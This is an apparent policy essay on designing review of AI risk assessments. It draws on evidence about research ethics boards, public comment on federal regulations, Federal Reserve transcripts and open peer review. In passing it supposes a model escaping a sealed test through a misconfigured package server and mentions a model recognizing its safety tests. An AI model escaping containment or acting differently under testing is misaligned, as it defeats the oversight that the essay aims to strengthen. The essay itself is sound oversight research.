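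Holly Fernandez Lynch, a medical ethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, says oversight of human research isn't "evidence-based", according to *Consortium Pushes for Evidence-Based Research Oversight* (2019). She helped found the AEREO consortium to change this. AEREO's *Recommendations* propose measuring how well participants understand what they agreed to, whether the harms that occurred were avoidable, and what taking part was like. The consortium also warns against an "audit culture" in which boards pursue good metrics for their own sake.

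The second of these measures would suit an AI company best. After each incident, someone could check whether the risk assessment had mentioned the danger, whether the committee had asked about it, and whether any employee had known. For example, when OpenAI paused its long-running model because the existing tests had missed some failures, this check could have shown whether the committee lacked information or misjudged the information it had. The check would still miss any problems the committee had prevented. The company could study those by planting known errors, much as GAO did with its fake device.

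### A review panel for AI research

Many boards decline to review AI research because it doesn't directly involve human subjects. Stanford University therefore created a separate panel, the Ethics and Society Review, which considers harm to society. The panel has power because a Stanford AI institute agreed not to release grants until applicants had completed the review, though the institute kept the final decision.

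Applicants describe, usually in about a page, what their project could do to society and what they will do about it. At least two professors read each proposal, one from a related field and one with a different perspective, and each rates their concern from 1 to 5. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying proposals. Its chairs then work with the researchers until the plan is reasonable, and recommend rejection only as a last resort.

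In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked for a response from the researchers on 16 of them, including all six of the large grants, and eventually supported all 41. Bernstein and colleagues looked more closely at the 35 smaller grants. On 26 of these, the panelists raised a risk that the researchers hadn't mentioned. So a small group can find many risks that a project team misses, at least when its members come from fields as different as anthropology and medicine. The panel's mix of fields partly reflects the argument for diverse readers.

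It is less clear how much the reviews changed the projects. Researchers from 23 of the 35 smaller projects answered a survey, and 58 percent said that the review had influenced their design. In interviews covering 15 projects, only four people could name a concrete change, though six others were at an early stage and expected the experience to shape their work. One engineering team reconsidered its whole research question and put privacy first. Another researcher had already collected the data that worried the panel and couldn't act on its concerns, which is a good argument for reviewing an AI project before the training run.

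All the respondents were willing to go through the process again, though 37 percent of those whom the panel hadn't asked for a response would do so only if they had to. Some people had applied for the grants because of the review, so the group may have been unusually sympathetic to it.

A medical researcher complained that the panel had raised ethical issues without helping to decide whether the benefits outweighed them. The panel was better at finding problems than at helping people judge them, even though small expert groups are supposed to be good at judging. The institute kept the requirement in later funding rounds, but the evaluation covers only the first year and can't show whether the finished projects did less harm.

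AI conferences have tried something similar after the research is done. In 2021, NeurIPS accepted several papers conditionally and rejected one on ethical grounds, and in 2023 the organizers of ICLR screened 190 papers with ethics flags. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) objects that earlier studies of such reviews looked at single rounds and did not examine whether the reviews shaped the research. It instead follows flagged papers from one submission to the next. An AI company could do this with successive risk reports by checking whether a weakness that reviewers pointed out in one report remains in the next.

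### How often AI safety researchers agree

None of this measures how well experts judge questions about AI safety. The nearest evidence comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which examines whether AI models can tell good safety research proposals from bad ones. That first required reliable answers from people.

The study recruited ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience, and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 proposals. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements within each pair, and revised their scores. The study tested a researcher's preference between two proposals by checking whether the people in the other pair shared it.

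| Preferences | How often a researcher in the other pair agreed |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence only, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence only, after discussion | 68% |
| The 92 pairs of proposals in the final test | 77% |

Two people guessing at random would agree half the time, so at first the researchers barely did better than chance. Discussion didn't help overall. It seems to have helped only when a researcher felt strongly confident afterwards, and that result rests on just 65 comparisons. The final 77 percent comes from pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other, so it measures agreement on the clearest cases, and the typical case is much harder. Baig and colleagues get 83 percent when they use only the 50 pairs in which another researcher had scored both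 proposals.

Agreement between researchers gives a rough estimate of their accuracy. Suppose that one proposal in each pair is better, and that each researcher independently picks it with probability *p*. Two researchers agree if both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². An agreement rate of 53 percent then means that each is right about 62 percent of the time, and a rate of 77 percent means about 87 percent. By Condorcet's theorem, a majority of five people who are each right 62 percent of the time is right about 72 percent of the time, well below the 84 percent for experts who are each right 70 percent of the time. If the researchers share mistaken assumptions, they are less accurate than their agreement suggests.

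Baig and colleagues also analysed recordings of the discussions to see why researchers disagreed. In 17 percent of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9 percent one didn't know about relevant earlier work. An extra reader can correct mistakes like these. But in 23 percent of cases the researchers had different expectations, for instance about how well a technique would work, and in 21 percent they weighted qualities such as importance and novelty differently. More readers would probably have added more disagreements of these kinds.

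Choosing a promising research project is a different task from deciding whether a model is safe to release. The researchers also had only 90 minutes to score 15 proposals, or about six minutes each, and a commenter on the *TASTE* forum post doubted that this was enough time to form a considered opinion. A committee that spends a week on one report should do better. Even so, the result makes it hard to assume that expertise alone will lead a small group to the right answer. A company could test its own committee with little effort by having members write down their verdicts separately before they meet and recording how often they differ.

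AI models are not yet a substitute. The best one in the August study, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences 60 percent of the time, and none of the others did clearly better than guessing.

### What defenders of the boards can reply

Defenders of the boards can fairly say that boards can be inconsistent without failing. Participants may be equally safe whether a board gives a study expedited or full review. Boards may also know different things about their local patients, such as how many would struggle to read a long consent form. And reasonable people can disagree about how much risk is acceptable. McWilliams and colleagues measured differences in procedure and in ratings of risk, but didn't show that any board had endangered anyone.

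This doesn't excuse the boards that asked Green's team for changes that would have made the study riskier, or the one that approved a fictitious device. If reasonable committees often reach different verdicts, an AI company with one committee will get a verdict that depends partly on who sits on it. That is a reason to require members to write down their reasoning, so that others can see which assumptions the decision depends on.

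Defenders also argue that boards do much of their good before anyone submits a protocol, because researchers drop or repair plans they expect a board to reject. If so, few rejections would be a sign of success. Stanford's panel provides some evidence for this. One engineer told the interviewers that the team had decided to spend two hours thinking up bad uses of its technology because "We don't want to be embarrassed". A count of the changes the panel requested would not include what the team fixed as a result.

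Nobody knows how large this effect is. It can also discourage worthwhile studies, which leaves no record either. The effect depends on what researchers think the reviewers will notice. A company that can choose a board for its fast approvals has little to fear from submitting a weak protocol. Likewise, a committee gives whoever writes the sealed-test assessment no reason to look into a package server that none of its members has heard of.

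## Whether wide comment changes decisions: public comment on regulations

US federal agencies employ many experts, but since 1946 the Administrative Procedure Act has required them to publish most draft regulations and invite objections before adopting them. This procedure, known as notice and comment, resembles open internal review with a named decision-maker, because anyone can object but the agency decides. The drafts, comments and final rules are public, so researchers can check whose objections changed the rules.

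### From draft to court

The process that Yackee (2019) describes in *The Politics of Rulemaking in the United States* has five main steps:

1. The agency publishes a proposed rule, along with its legal authority, reasoning and evidence. A White House office reviews the most important drafts beforehand.
2. Any person or organization can send written comments, usually for a month or more.
3. The agency considers the comments and decides whether to keep, change or drop each part of the draft.
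4. It publishes the final rule and explains its decisions, including its answers to significant comments.
5. People and organizations that the rule harms can ask a court to strike it down.

The duty to answer comments comes largely from the courts. In the 1970s judges began requiring agencies to explain their decisions fully and became more likely to overturn a rule if the agency hadn't responded meaningfully to comments. An agency can still reject every comment if it gives adequate reasons, and judges generally defer to it on scientific and technical questions.

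A judge can therefore enforce the duty without being an expert. If the sealed test had needed a regulation, a judge could have seen that an engineer had reported a way out and the agency had ignored her, even without understanding package servers.

Pritchard (2026), in *Judicial Review of SEC Rulemaking*, examines 336 rules that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted after public comment between 1995 and 2024. Challengers took 27 of them to court and won at least once against 15. The SEC was more likely to lose when challengers argued that it had ignored comments than when they made constitutional arguments. Although lawsuits are uncommon, an agency can't be sure which rules it will have to defend, so it has a reason to answer comments on all of them.

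Unlike public comment on regulations, internal reviews usually give people no way to challenge a decision for ignoring their comments. Anthropic passes staff feedback to its directors and trustees, but an employee can't challenge an approval on the ground that the chief executive never answered her.

### Whose comments change rules

Businesses seem to have more influence than other commenters. Yackee and Yackee (2006) analysed almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001 and found that business commenters had an important influence on the final rules, while other commenters didn't. Businesses also had more influence when they made up a larger share of the commenters. In a sample of 40 rules from the same years, businesses filed 57 percent of the comments, according to the Center for Progressive Reform.

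One explanation is that businesses write better comments. In *Rethinking Regulatory Democracy*, Cuéllar (2005) studied thousands of comments on three regulations covering financial privacy, nuclear power and campaign finance. Members of the public nearly always raised concerns that the agency was legally supposed to consider, including some that interest groups hadn't raised, but their comments were much less sophisticated. Agencies were more likely to accept suggestions from sophisticated comments, even after Cuéllar controlled for who sent them.

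One example is the privacy rule, which the US Treasury proposed after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Under the proposal, banks would search their records for customers whom law enforcement suspected of terrorism or money laundering, without telling those customers. According to Cuéllar's 2004 draft of the article, more than 70 percent of the comments came from individuals worried about privacy. The Treasury's explanation of the final rule didn't mention privacy. The Treasury did change the rule in response to businesses, for example by normally limiting searches to accounts from the past twelve months.

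One member of the public opposed the whole law, which the Treasury had no power to repeal. Officials could have acted on a request for regular audits of the searches, which would have expressed a similar worry. An AI company could ask a safety researcher to help employees turn their objections into requests it can act on. For example, the employee who thought the sealed test shouldn't happen at all might name the result that would make it too dangerous to continue.

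The other explanation is that agencies listen to people who can cause them trouble. Du, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Comments that Count*, traced the effects of 6,621 letters on 25 SEC rules about how companies are run. The SEC cited 61 percent of the letters from public companies in its final decisions, compared with 7 percent of those from individuals. Companies kept their advantage when the researchers controlled for the letters' length and sophistication, as scored by an AI model. Academics' letters were on average more than twice as long as companies' letters, yet companies received 69 percent more citations. The researchers think this is partly because companies can afford to sue.

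*SEC Rulemaking* (Pritchard, Guseva and colleagues, 2025) also supports this explanation. It found that comments by academics had no statistically significant effect at any stage. In *Who Really Shapes SEC Rules?*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Downing, Pündrich and Voelcker add that the SEC cites experts far more often than their influence on its rules would predict. The SEC seems to use experts' letters to explain its decisions even when it rejects what they asked for. An AI company could treat its safety researchers the same way, so how often a decision quotes them would be a poor measure of their influence.

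Both explanations are probably partly right, and each suggests a different problem for the engineer. Her two lines about the package server are specific and easy to check, but they don't look sophisticated, and she can't sue anyone. Whoever sorts the comments should therefore ask what would follow if a comment were true before considering who wrote it or how well they argued it.

### Ten thousand copies of one letter

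Advocacy groups often ask their supporters to send an agency the same letter. Prasad, in *Are Agencies Responsive to Mass Comment Campaigns?*, reports a study with Balla and other colleagues of how the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) handled such campaigns on 21 proposed rules between 2012 and 2016. They compared the campaigns with comments that companies and organizations had written for themselves:

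| | Mass campaigns | Comments from companies and organizations |
|---|---|---|
| Number compared | 720 | 417 |
| Share that the EPA acknowledged | 81% | 79% |
| Average number of times the EPA cited them | 3 | 14 |
| Consistency between requested and actual changes | 26% | 42% |

The EPA considered the campaigns, but it treated each one more like a single short comment than thousands of separate ones. That is reasonable when the aim is to find flaws, since extra copies of a letter add nothing new. Campaign letters averaged only 223 words and mostly expressed support or opposition. Campaigns also tended to ask for stricter rules, while businesses often asked for later deadlines or fewer requirements. The EPA may find a deadline easier to change, so how people wrote their comments may not explain the whole gap.

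These percentages also don't prove that any comment caused a change, because the EPA might have made some of the changes anyway. The Mercatus Center paper *When Will They Listen?* found that, for rules with large economic effects, agencies made changes in response to 42 percent of the issues commenters raised. They did so more than half the time when commenters only wanted clearer wording, and significantly less often when they wanted a different policy. Du and colleagues counted 49 material changes, or about two per rule, and 100 minor ones in the 25 SEC rules they studied.

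An organized group that submits a detailed comment gets some of what it asks for perhaps two times in five, and the comment usually changes a provision without changing the overall decision. EDGI's *What Happens to a Public Comment After It Is Submitted* says that final rules rarely differ drastically from the drafts. Some evidence suggests an even smaller effect, including a study of 1,707 New Jersey regulations, published by the Cato Institute, which found that the procedural requirements had little effect on agencies.

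A process that mostly changes details could still be worthwhile for an AI company. The engineer, for example, only needs someone to change one connection to one server. An employee who believes the company shouldn't release the model at all has less reason to hope the process will help.

### Fake comments and AI-written ones

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission repealed its net neutrality rules, which had barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. The commission received more than 22 million comments on the repeal. In 2021 the New York Attorney General found that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel 2021). A campaign funded by the broadband industry was responsible for about 8.5 million, and a 19-year-old college student for another 7.7 million, according to Government Technology's *How many 2017 public comments on net neutrality were fake?*.

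Marcum and Paine (2026) point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that high comment totals attract attention and that people use them to gauge support for a rule. This can give people a reason to fake comments, even though the law doesn't require agencies to consider how many they get. Marcum and Paine, who both used to handle public comments as federal officials, worry that the totals hide the few comments with information an agency could use.

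The totals were also easy to inflate. Until September 2026, the government asked people on its comment website how many others their comment represented, and added that number to the total without checking it. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, describe testing this on a proposal with 310 comments. By the next day, its displayed total was more than a million. Reporters had also written that a controversial proposal on research grants had 500,000 comments, when it had about 164,000.

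Software can group identical letters fairly easily. One agency reduced 300,000 comments to 30,000 distinct ones, according to the White House's *Modernizing the Regulatory Comment Process* (2024). AI makes this harder because it can word every letter differently. Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (June 2026) quoted a Bloomberg report that AI was helping to generate large numbers of comments on energy projects and environmental rules, and that some agencies were considering systems to screen them out.

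Agencies are also using AI to read comments. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has a generative AI tool that analyses them, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*. Former officials warn that courts may overturn decisions made this way. Congress has been considering a bill on mass and computer-generated comments for more than two years. The House Oversight Committee's (2024) version would have required agencies to label mass comments and adopt policies on computer-generated ones. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026) has a similar purpose, but also states that mass comments are a vital part of the process.

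An AI company can avoid fake commenters by having employees log in, but 3,000 real employees could still each submit ten pages of AI-written objections, much like the reports that overwhelmed some bug bounties. Screening out AI-written comments would be a mistake, because an engineer may have used AI to write up what she knows about her server. The company could instead answer each distinct argument once and let commenters check that the answer covers theirs. If it uses a model to group the arguments, a person should read a sample of the original comments, particularly when that model is the one being assessed.

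### Asking after the decision

Critics of notice and comment argue that agencies ask for comments too late. By the time an agency publishes a draft, it has usually produced a complete policy and negotiated it with other officials. If it then changes the rule too much, it may have to invite comments again. Anyone who wants influence therefore has to get involved earlier, and businesses are better at this. *Rulemaking in the Shade*, by Wagner, Barnes and Peters, examined 90 EPA rules on toxic substances. Regulated firms dominated both the EPA's informal meetings and the detailed comments, according to The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms*.

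Downing and colleagues measured firms' early advantage by having an AI model compare more than 65,000 letters with 417 proposed SEC rules. Firms agreed with the SEC's drafts 64 percent of the time and small investors 39 percent. Among commenters on the same question, firms were 7.9 percentage points more likely than average to agree with the draft. For provisions the SEC adopted, this advantage shrank to 1.2 points. When the SEC dropped a provision, the decision matched small investors' views more often than average and firms' views less often. Open comment may therefore have reduced the advantage firms gained beforehand, mainly by helping to stop some proposals.

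Defenders reply that the prospect of comments can change a draft before it is published. An agency that expects a lawsuit over a provision may remove it from the draft, just as the author of a risk assessment may check a claim because colleagues will read it. Researchers who compare drafts with final rules would miss this effect. Firms often agree with SEC drafts, which fits this explanation because firms are the most likely to sue. Successful private lobbying could also explain their agreement. Firms that met SEC officials were about 7 points more likely to agree with the draft, and nobody has separated the two effects.

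A more cynical possibility is that agencies propose rules stricter than they want so that they can appear to compromise. Du and colleagues tested this using share prices. If investors had expected the SEC's concessions, the final rules shouldn't have affected the shares of the companies that asked for them. But when the SEC adopted changes that favoured managers and cited a company's letter in support, the company's shares fell by about 0.7 percent relative to the market over three days. Shares in companies that asked for such changes but didn't get this result rose by about as much. The final decisions evidently surprised investors, so it isn't clear that the SEC had settled everything in advance.

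The simplest remedy is to ask for comments sooner. Yackee and her colleagues studied 36 rules for which the Department of Transportation had invited comments before it wrote a draft. Early commenters appeared to influence the drafts and sometimes prevented rules they didn't want. An AI company could similarly circulate a one-page plan while it is still designing a test, and the full assessment later. The engineer could then mention her server while the design is still easy to change. Fixing the connection will be much harder if she first hears of the test a week before a launch that executives have already promised to customers.

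### Who would dominate inside a company

Businesses comment on regulations partly because they bear the costs, while the benefits are spread across the public. The incentives inside an AI company are similar. The team that built a product loses most if its release is delayed, while many of the people a delay might protect don't work at the company. That team would probably send long, well-informed comments in favour of release.

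Senior staff would also have an advantage because they can talk to the author before there is a draft, as firms do with the SEC, and because junior employees may hesitate to contradict them. But Kinnard's study of comments from members of Congress on SEC rules between 2010 and 2022 found that the SEC responded to the quality of a comment rather than to the legislator's institutional power. This is only mildly reassuring, because senior staff may have a say in a reviewer's promotion, which members of Congress don't have with SEC officials. To limit the influence of rank, a company could remove commenters' names before anyone sorts the comments, and have authors list the people they consulted while drafting.

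A duty to answer comments could even strengthen people who are already powerful. The Regulatory Review argues that court enforcement favours regulated firms, because they send most of the detailed comments that agencies have to answer. Holm and Goodwin (2025), in *Beyond Notice-and-Comment*, likewise describe organized interests filling the record with material for later lawsuits. A product team could similarly send forty pages of objections to a proposed safeguard. A length limit would help without affecting an engineer who needs only two lines.

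### What could replace the courts

The duty to answer objections is weak if the executive alone decides whether her answers are good enough. An AI company would need a reviewer she can't dismiss, who can compare each substantial objection with its answer and send the approval back if the answer doesn't address the objection. Like a judge, the reviewer could leave the technical decision to the executive.

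The board of directors has the authority to do this. At OpenAI, the part-time directors on the board's safety committee would need staff to read 200 objections. Anthropic's trustees would need time to read the feedback and the power to return an approval. An outside assessor such as METR could read everything and publish its criticisms, but it can't reverse a decision.

An assessor could check the answers and report inadequate ones to the directors or trustees, who could suspend the approval until the executive replied properly. OpenAI's board committee is due to receive unredacted findings from Transluce, so part of this reporting channel already exists.

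This review would have to be faster and cheaper than a court's. A judge can strike down a regulation after it takes effect, but a ruling can't bring back a model that has already escaped through a package server. Pritchard also found that those who sue the SEC are mostly well-funded businesses and organized groups, not scattered individual investors. An employee should be able to appeal by writing one sentence about what the answer missed.

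Some scholars think court review has made agencies spend too much time justifying their rules, though Yackee's research disputes how much this slows them down. Agencies can also avoid the comment process by issuing informal guidance instead of a regulation. Similarly, a project lead who dreads 200 questions might describe a new model as a minor update that needs no assessment. The assessor should therefore check a sample of projects that nobody submitted for review.

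## Whether being seen makes people more candid or more guarded

Open review can leave a record of who questioned a risk assessment and who defended it. Economists predict that such a record has two effects on people, called discipline and conformity. Discipline means they may prepare better because others will see how much they know. Conformity means they may go along with the group because being wrong alone looks worse than being wrong with everyone else. The engineer might check her package server's settings before commenting on the sealed test, or she might keep quiet because nobody else has objected.

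Newcomers should feel both pressures most, since they have the most to prove. But some theories predict that people who are confident in their ability will exaggerate their disagreements to stand out.

### The Federal Reserve's hidden transcripts

The best evidence comes from the committee that sets US interest rates, whose 19 members are the Federal Reserve's seven governors and the presidents of its 12 regional banks. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes, and members believed that staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, the chair, Alan Greenspan, revealed that staff had typed up the recordings first and kept the transcripts. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay, and later extended this to new ones. Greenspan had warned that publication would stop members from voicing "half-thought-through,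 but nonetheless potentially valuable, notions".

The news surprised most members, so researchers can compare meetings that members thought were private with meetings they expected the public to read about. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, compared the four years on either side of the change. They counted each member's words, statements, questions and numbers. They also used a topic model, software that groups words that tend to appear together, to estimate what each member talked about and how likely the member was to go along with Greenspan's proposal.

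They analysed two parts of each meeting separately. In the first, members give views on the economy that they have spent weeks preparing. In the second, the chair proposes a policy and the others respond, with less time to prepare. After the change, the policy discussion became more like a series of speeches. The average member used 30 percent more words in it but made 16 percent fewer statements and asked 29 percent fewer questions.

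But the economy was also changing, and the Fed had begun lightly editing the transcripts, which may have removed some short remarks. Hansen and colleagues therefore compared newer members with more experienced ones at the same meetings, so that anything affecting everyone equally would cancel out. The table shows how newcomers changed relative to colleagues with 20 more years at the Fed, as a percentage of the average before 1993.

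| What the researchers measured | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of policy |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers mentioned | 48% more | 78% more |
| Statements made | No clear change | 34% fewer |
| Questions asked | No clear change | 52% fewer |
| Similarity to colleagues' topics | 1 to 7% lower | 6% higher on one of three measures |
| Estimated chance of not dissenting | Not estimated | 3.5% higher |

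Newcomers seem to have prepared more and brought new subjects to the first discussion, then withdrawn from the second. When the researchers repeated the analysis as if the change had happened in October 1990, they found almost no such differences, so newcomers weren't already changing in this way.

To find out which effect was larger, Hansen and colleagues measured each member's influence by how closely the topics that member raised matched those that colleagues discussed later. They gave more weight to influence on influential colleagues. Newcomers became more influential after the change, including over what Greenspan talked about at the next meeting. The researchers conclude that better preparation at least made up for the loss of candour.

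But a member can influence what a committee discusses without improving its decisions, and the researchers don't claim that interest-rate policy got better. A newcomer who brings useful data but doesn't voice her doubts about the chair's proposal would score well on their measure, though in a safety committee those doubts might matter more than the data.

### Less dissent on the record

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, studied the same change and reached a less favourable conclusion. They found that members openly disagreed with Greenspan's proposals less often once they knew the public would read the transcripts.

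In *Transparency and Pre-meetings*, Swank, Swank and Visser (2006) report that voting members voiced disagreement 48 times in 32 meetings before the change and 27 times in 32 meetings after it. Among governors, the number fell from 17 to 5. Swank and colleagues suspect that the real debate had moved elsewhere. Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, recalled that the governors met Greenspan the day before and that these talks were "a much truer give-and-take" than the official meeting. The regional presidents weren't there. Governors also almost stopped voting against the chair. They dissented 204 times between 1957 and 1993, but figures in Calomiris (2020) show only four dissents in the next 20 years.

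Hansen and colleagues reply that their results get stronger when they leave out the governors, so private talks among governors can't explain them. This answers the objection to their findings about newcomers, but it doesn't show that the governors kept their debate on the record. An AI company that published its safety committee's discussions could likewise find that members had already decided everything in private.

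Less dissent isn't necessarily bad, because some dissent reflects a member's habits rather than the evidence. *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) analyses 5,570 recommendations from 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008. It uses a mathematical model to estimate how often each member recommended the right policy for the state of the economy. Members who usually favoured high or low rates played down that preference when the public would be able to read what they had said, to look competent and unbiased. Publication made correct recommendations more likely overall and in recessions, but less likely in booms.

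Two studies therefore find that publication helped on balance, but for different reasons. Hansen and colleagues credit better preparation, while Iaryczower and colleagues doubt that preparation is the main issue, since members have large staffs to prepare for them. The result from Iaryczower and colleagues depends on their model correctly identifying the policy each situation called for. Nobody can yet make a similar estimate for AI risk, because it is rarely clear afterwards whether a company was right to release an AI model.

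The Bank of England has tried to keep the benefits of both privacy and publication. Its rate-setting committee debates freely on the first day of a meeting, and on the second day members read out prepared explanations of their positions. The Bank publishes transcripts only of the second day, after eight years. Kevin Warsh, who recommended this arrangement in 2014 and now chairs the Fed, has argued for something similar there. According to Reuters' *Curbing release of Fed meeting transcripts may improve debate* (2026), he said officials on tape "instinctively tend to hedge their bets". Donald Kohn, a former Fed vice chair, told Reuters that publication had somewhat impeded discussion but also made members prepare more.

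A safety committee could likewise argue in private and then have each member write a recommendation, with reasons, for the staff to read. Employees who comment on an assessment probably face more pressure to conform than the Fed's members did. The Fed's members knew that outsiders would read their words years later, whereas an employee's manager may read her comment the same afternoon and decide on her promotion the next month.

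### Signed and published peer reviews

Scientific journals usually keep reviewers anonymous, but some have run experiments in which they named reviewers or published the reviews. Susan van Rooyen and colleagues ran two trials at the British Medical Journal. In the first, published in 1999, they sent each of 125 papers to two reviewers and randomly chose one to be named to the paper's authors. Named and anonymous reviewers wrote reviews of about the same quality, took about the same time and made similar recommendations. But 35 percent of those asked to be named declined to review, compared with 23 percent of those who would stay anonymous.

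By the second trial, in 2010, the journal's reviewers already signed their reviews. The researchers told some of them that their reviews might also appear on the web. The quality of the reviews didn't change, but these reviewers spent about 25 minutes longer on each one. More than half of the reviewers invited refused to take part, so the result may not hold for people who strongly dislike being seen.

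Other trials have been more favourable. *The academic impact of Open Science* describes a trial at a psychiatry journal in which reviewers who signed their reviews wrote better and more courteous ones, and were more likely to recommend publication. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, which examined seven randomized trials, found slightly better reports under open review and fewer recommendations to reject. Both predictions may therefore be right, since reviewers took a little more care and were also a little gentler. An AI company would welcome the extra care, but gentler reviewers might let a weak safety argument through.

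Publishing reviews without names seems to do less harm. Bravo, Grimaldo and colleagues (2019), in *The effect of publishing peer review reports on referee behavior*, studied 18,525 reviews at five journals that began publishing them. The share of invited reviewers who accepted fell from 44 to 31 percent, but it also fell at similar journals that hadn't made the change. After allowing for such trends, the researchers found no significant effect on reviewers' willingness to review, their recommendations or their speed.

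The reviewers could choose whether to sign, and only 8.1 percent did. Those who signed wrote noticeably more positive reviews, probably because people are happier to put their names to praise. If an AI company took only signed comments seriously, it could get too favourable a picture of its own assessment. The journals also published reviews only for papers they accepted, so if a reviewer successfully argued for rejection, her criticism was not made public.

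ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, is more open. It posts submissions, reviews and the discussion between authors and reviewers on a public website called OpenReview, even for papers it rejects, but it hides the reviewers' names. Every paper gets the same treatment, so it is hard to tell whether openness improves the reviews. The response to a leak in November 2025 showed how much the conference depends on anonymity. A software fault on OpenReview had exposed reviewers' names during the discussion. Authors could have used the names to pressure reviewers, so the organizers restored the reviews to their state before the discussion and moved the people overseeing each paper to different papers.

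In 2022, Charvi Rastogi and colleagues randomly assigned reviewers at UAI, another machine-learning conference, to discuss papers either under their names or anonymously. They compared how much reviewers discussed, how polite they were and how much senior reviewers swayed the decision. Overall, they found small differences in favour of anonymity. Reviewers at a conference rarely work for one another, so hiding names could matter more in a company.

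### Three kinds of visibility

These studies tested different kinds of transparency. A company can show people the document under review, the discussion of it, or who said what.

| Study | What became visible | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve, 1993 | The discussion and who said what | The public, after five years |
| British Medical Journal, 1999 | Who wrote the review | The paper's authors |
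| British Medical Journal, 2010 | The signed review | The public, as well as the authors |
| Five journals, Bravo and colleagues | The review, with the name only if the reviewer agreed | The public |
| UAI, 2022 | Who said what | The other reviewers |

None of these studies tested the effect of showing the document itself to more people, which is the central idea of open internal review. The evidence that visibility makes people guarded is mostly about attaching their names to what they say, so a company could accept all of it and still let every employee read the risk assessment.

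The document is the easiest of the three to open on its own. Employees could read the assessment and send comments privately to a named owner, who would publish only the answers. This protects a shy commenter, but nobody else can correct her if she is mistaken or notice that the owner has misunderstood her. The company could instead publish the comments without names, as ICLR does. Opening the discussion without the document would be hard, because commenters have to refer to what they are criticizing.

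The company can also name some people and not others. An executive who approves a model should do so under her own name, because accountability depends on it and she has the authority to withstand criticism. A junior engineer with a question about a server can go unnamed, because she lacks that authority and her colleagues can check her claim without knowing who made it.

### What anonymity costs

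Anonymity makes it harder to follow up on a comment. Suppose the engineer reports the package server anonymously. The project team tries to reach the internet through it, the connection fails, and they close the comment. They may have tried the wrong server, but they can't ask her which one she meant. A system that lets the company reply to an anonymous commenter would solve this, provided she checks for replies.

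Credibility is a harder problem for claims that are difficult to check, such as a warning that a model recognized its safety tests. Readers will take such a warning more seriously from someone who has spent months studying the model's behaviour than from someone who has read one alarming article, but they can't tell the two apart if both are anonymous.

An internal auditor or outside assessor could know the commenter's identity and confirm only what matters, for example that she works with the model every day. She would have to trust this person not to reveal her name, and the description would have to be vague enough to fit several people. The company could also let her keep the same pseudonym across assessments, so that readers could see how often she had been right. But the longer she used it, the more easily colleagues could recognize her from her writing and interests.

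Hiding names may also make people prepare less carefully. The Fed's newcomers probably prepared more because the transcripts would show who had said what, whereas anonymous commenters get no credit or blame for the quality of their comments. The company could let people claim their comments after the decision, when they know how colleagues reacted, but experience at journals suggests that few would claim their harshest ones.

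### Documents that may end up in court

The people who write risk assessments may become guarded too. In a US lawsuit, each side can usually demand the other's relevant documents through a process called discovery. A sentence such as "we think there is a 5 percent chance that this safeguard fails" may help a colleague decide what to fix, but after an accident a lawyer can read it aloud to a jury. An author who expects this may instead write that the safeguard is "broadly effective".

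General Motors is an extreme example of such caution. In 2014 it recalled millions of cars because a faulty ignition switch could turn off the engine and disable the airbags. US regulators then published a 2008 training presentation in which GM told employees to avoid nearly 70 words and phrases, including "defect", "dangerous" and "problem". GM suggested writing "does not perform to design" instead of "defect". Anton Valukas, the lawyer who led GM's internal investigation, found that some employees took no notes at important safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers didn't want them to.

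Technology companies have done similar things. In 2024 Amit Mehta, the judge in the US government's case against Google over its search business, wrote that Google had trained its employees, "rather effectively, not to create 'bad' evidence". That case was about competition rather than safety, but it shows that a company can change how its staff write.

At both companies, people were guarded because a court might read what they wrote, not because thousands of colleagues would. An ordinary risk assessment can be subject to discovery whether six employees have seen it or 3,000. Legal exposure is therefore mainly a reason not to write candidly at all, and it also applies to a closed committee that relies on written assessments.

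Wide sharing does add some risk. US law protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers about legal advice, but the company may lose this protection if it sends the advice to people who don't need it. It should therefore keep legal advice out of the shared assessment. A leak also becomes more likely with more readers, and the company may respond by restricting everyone's access. Each comment can also become evidence that the company knew about a danger. If the engineer warns about her server, the company ignores her and a model escapes, her two lines could badly damage its defense in court.

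That last risk also gives the company a reason to deal with her warning. A record showing that an executive investigated the server and fixed the connection would help the company's defence. Lawyers who worry about comments should therefore want fewer unanswered ones. The company can answer comments or discourage them, which takes less effort until something goes wrong.

There is no direct evidence on whether risk assessments become vaguer when more colleagues read them. The Fed's experience suggests that prepared statements might not become vaguer, since members used more numbers once they expected publication, although they also became less willing to disagree. A company could test this by telling a random selection of authors that all staff will read their assessment and the rest that only the committee will. People who don't know what each author was told could then count the claims specific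 enough to check.

The law could also make candour less risky. Since 2005 the United States has shielded many reports that hospitals prepare for patient-safety organizations from use in lawsuits, while patients can still obtain their ordinary medical records. A similar rule for AI could protect employees' comments and the company's answers but leave test results and the assessment open to discovery. People harmed by a model would still lose some evidence of what the company had known, so the protection would be easier to justify if regulators could read everything it covered.

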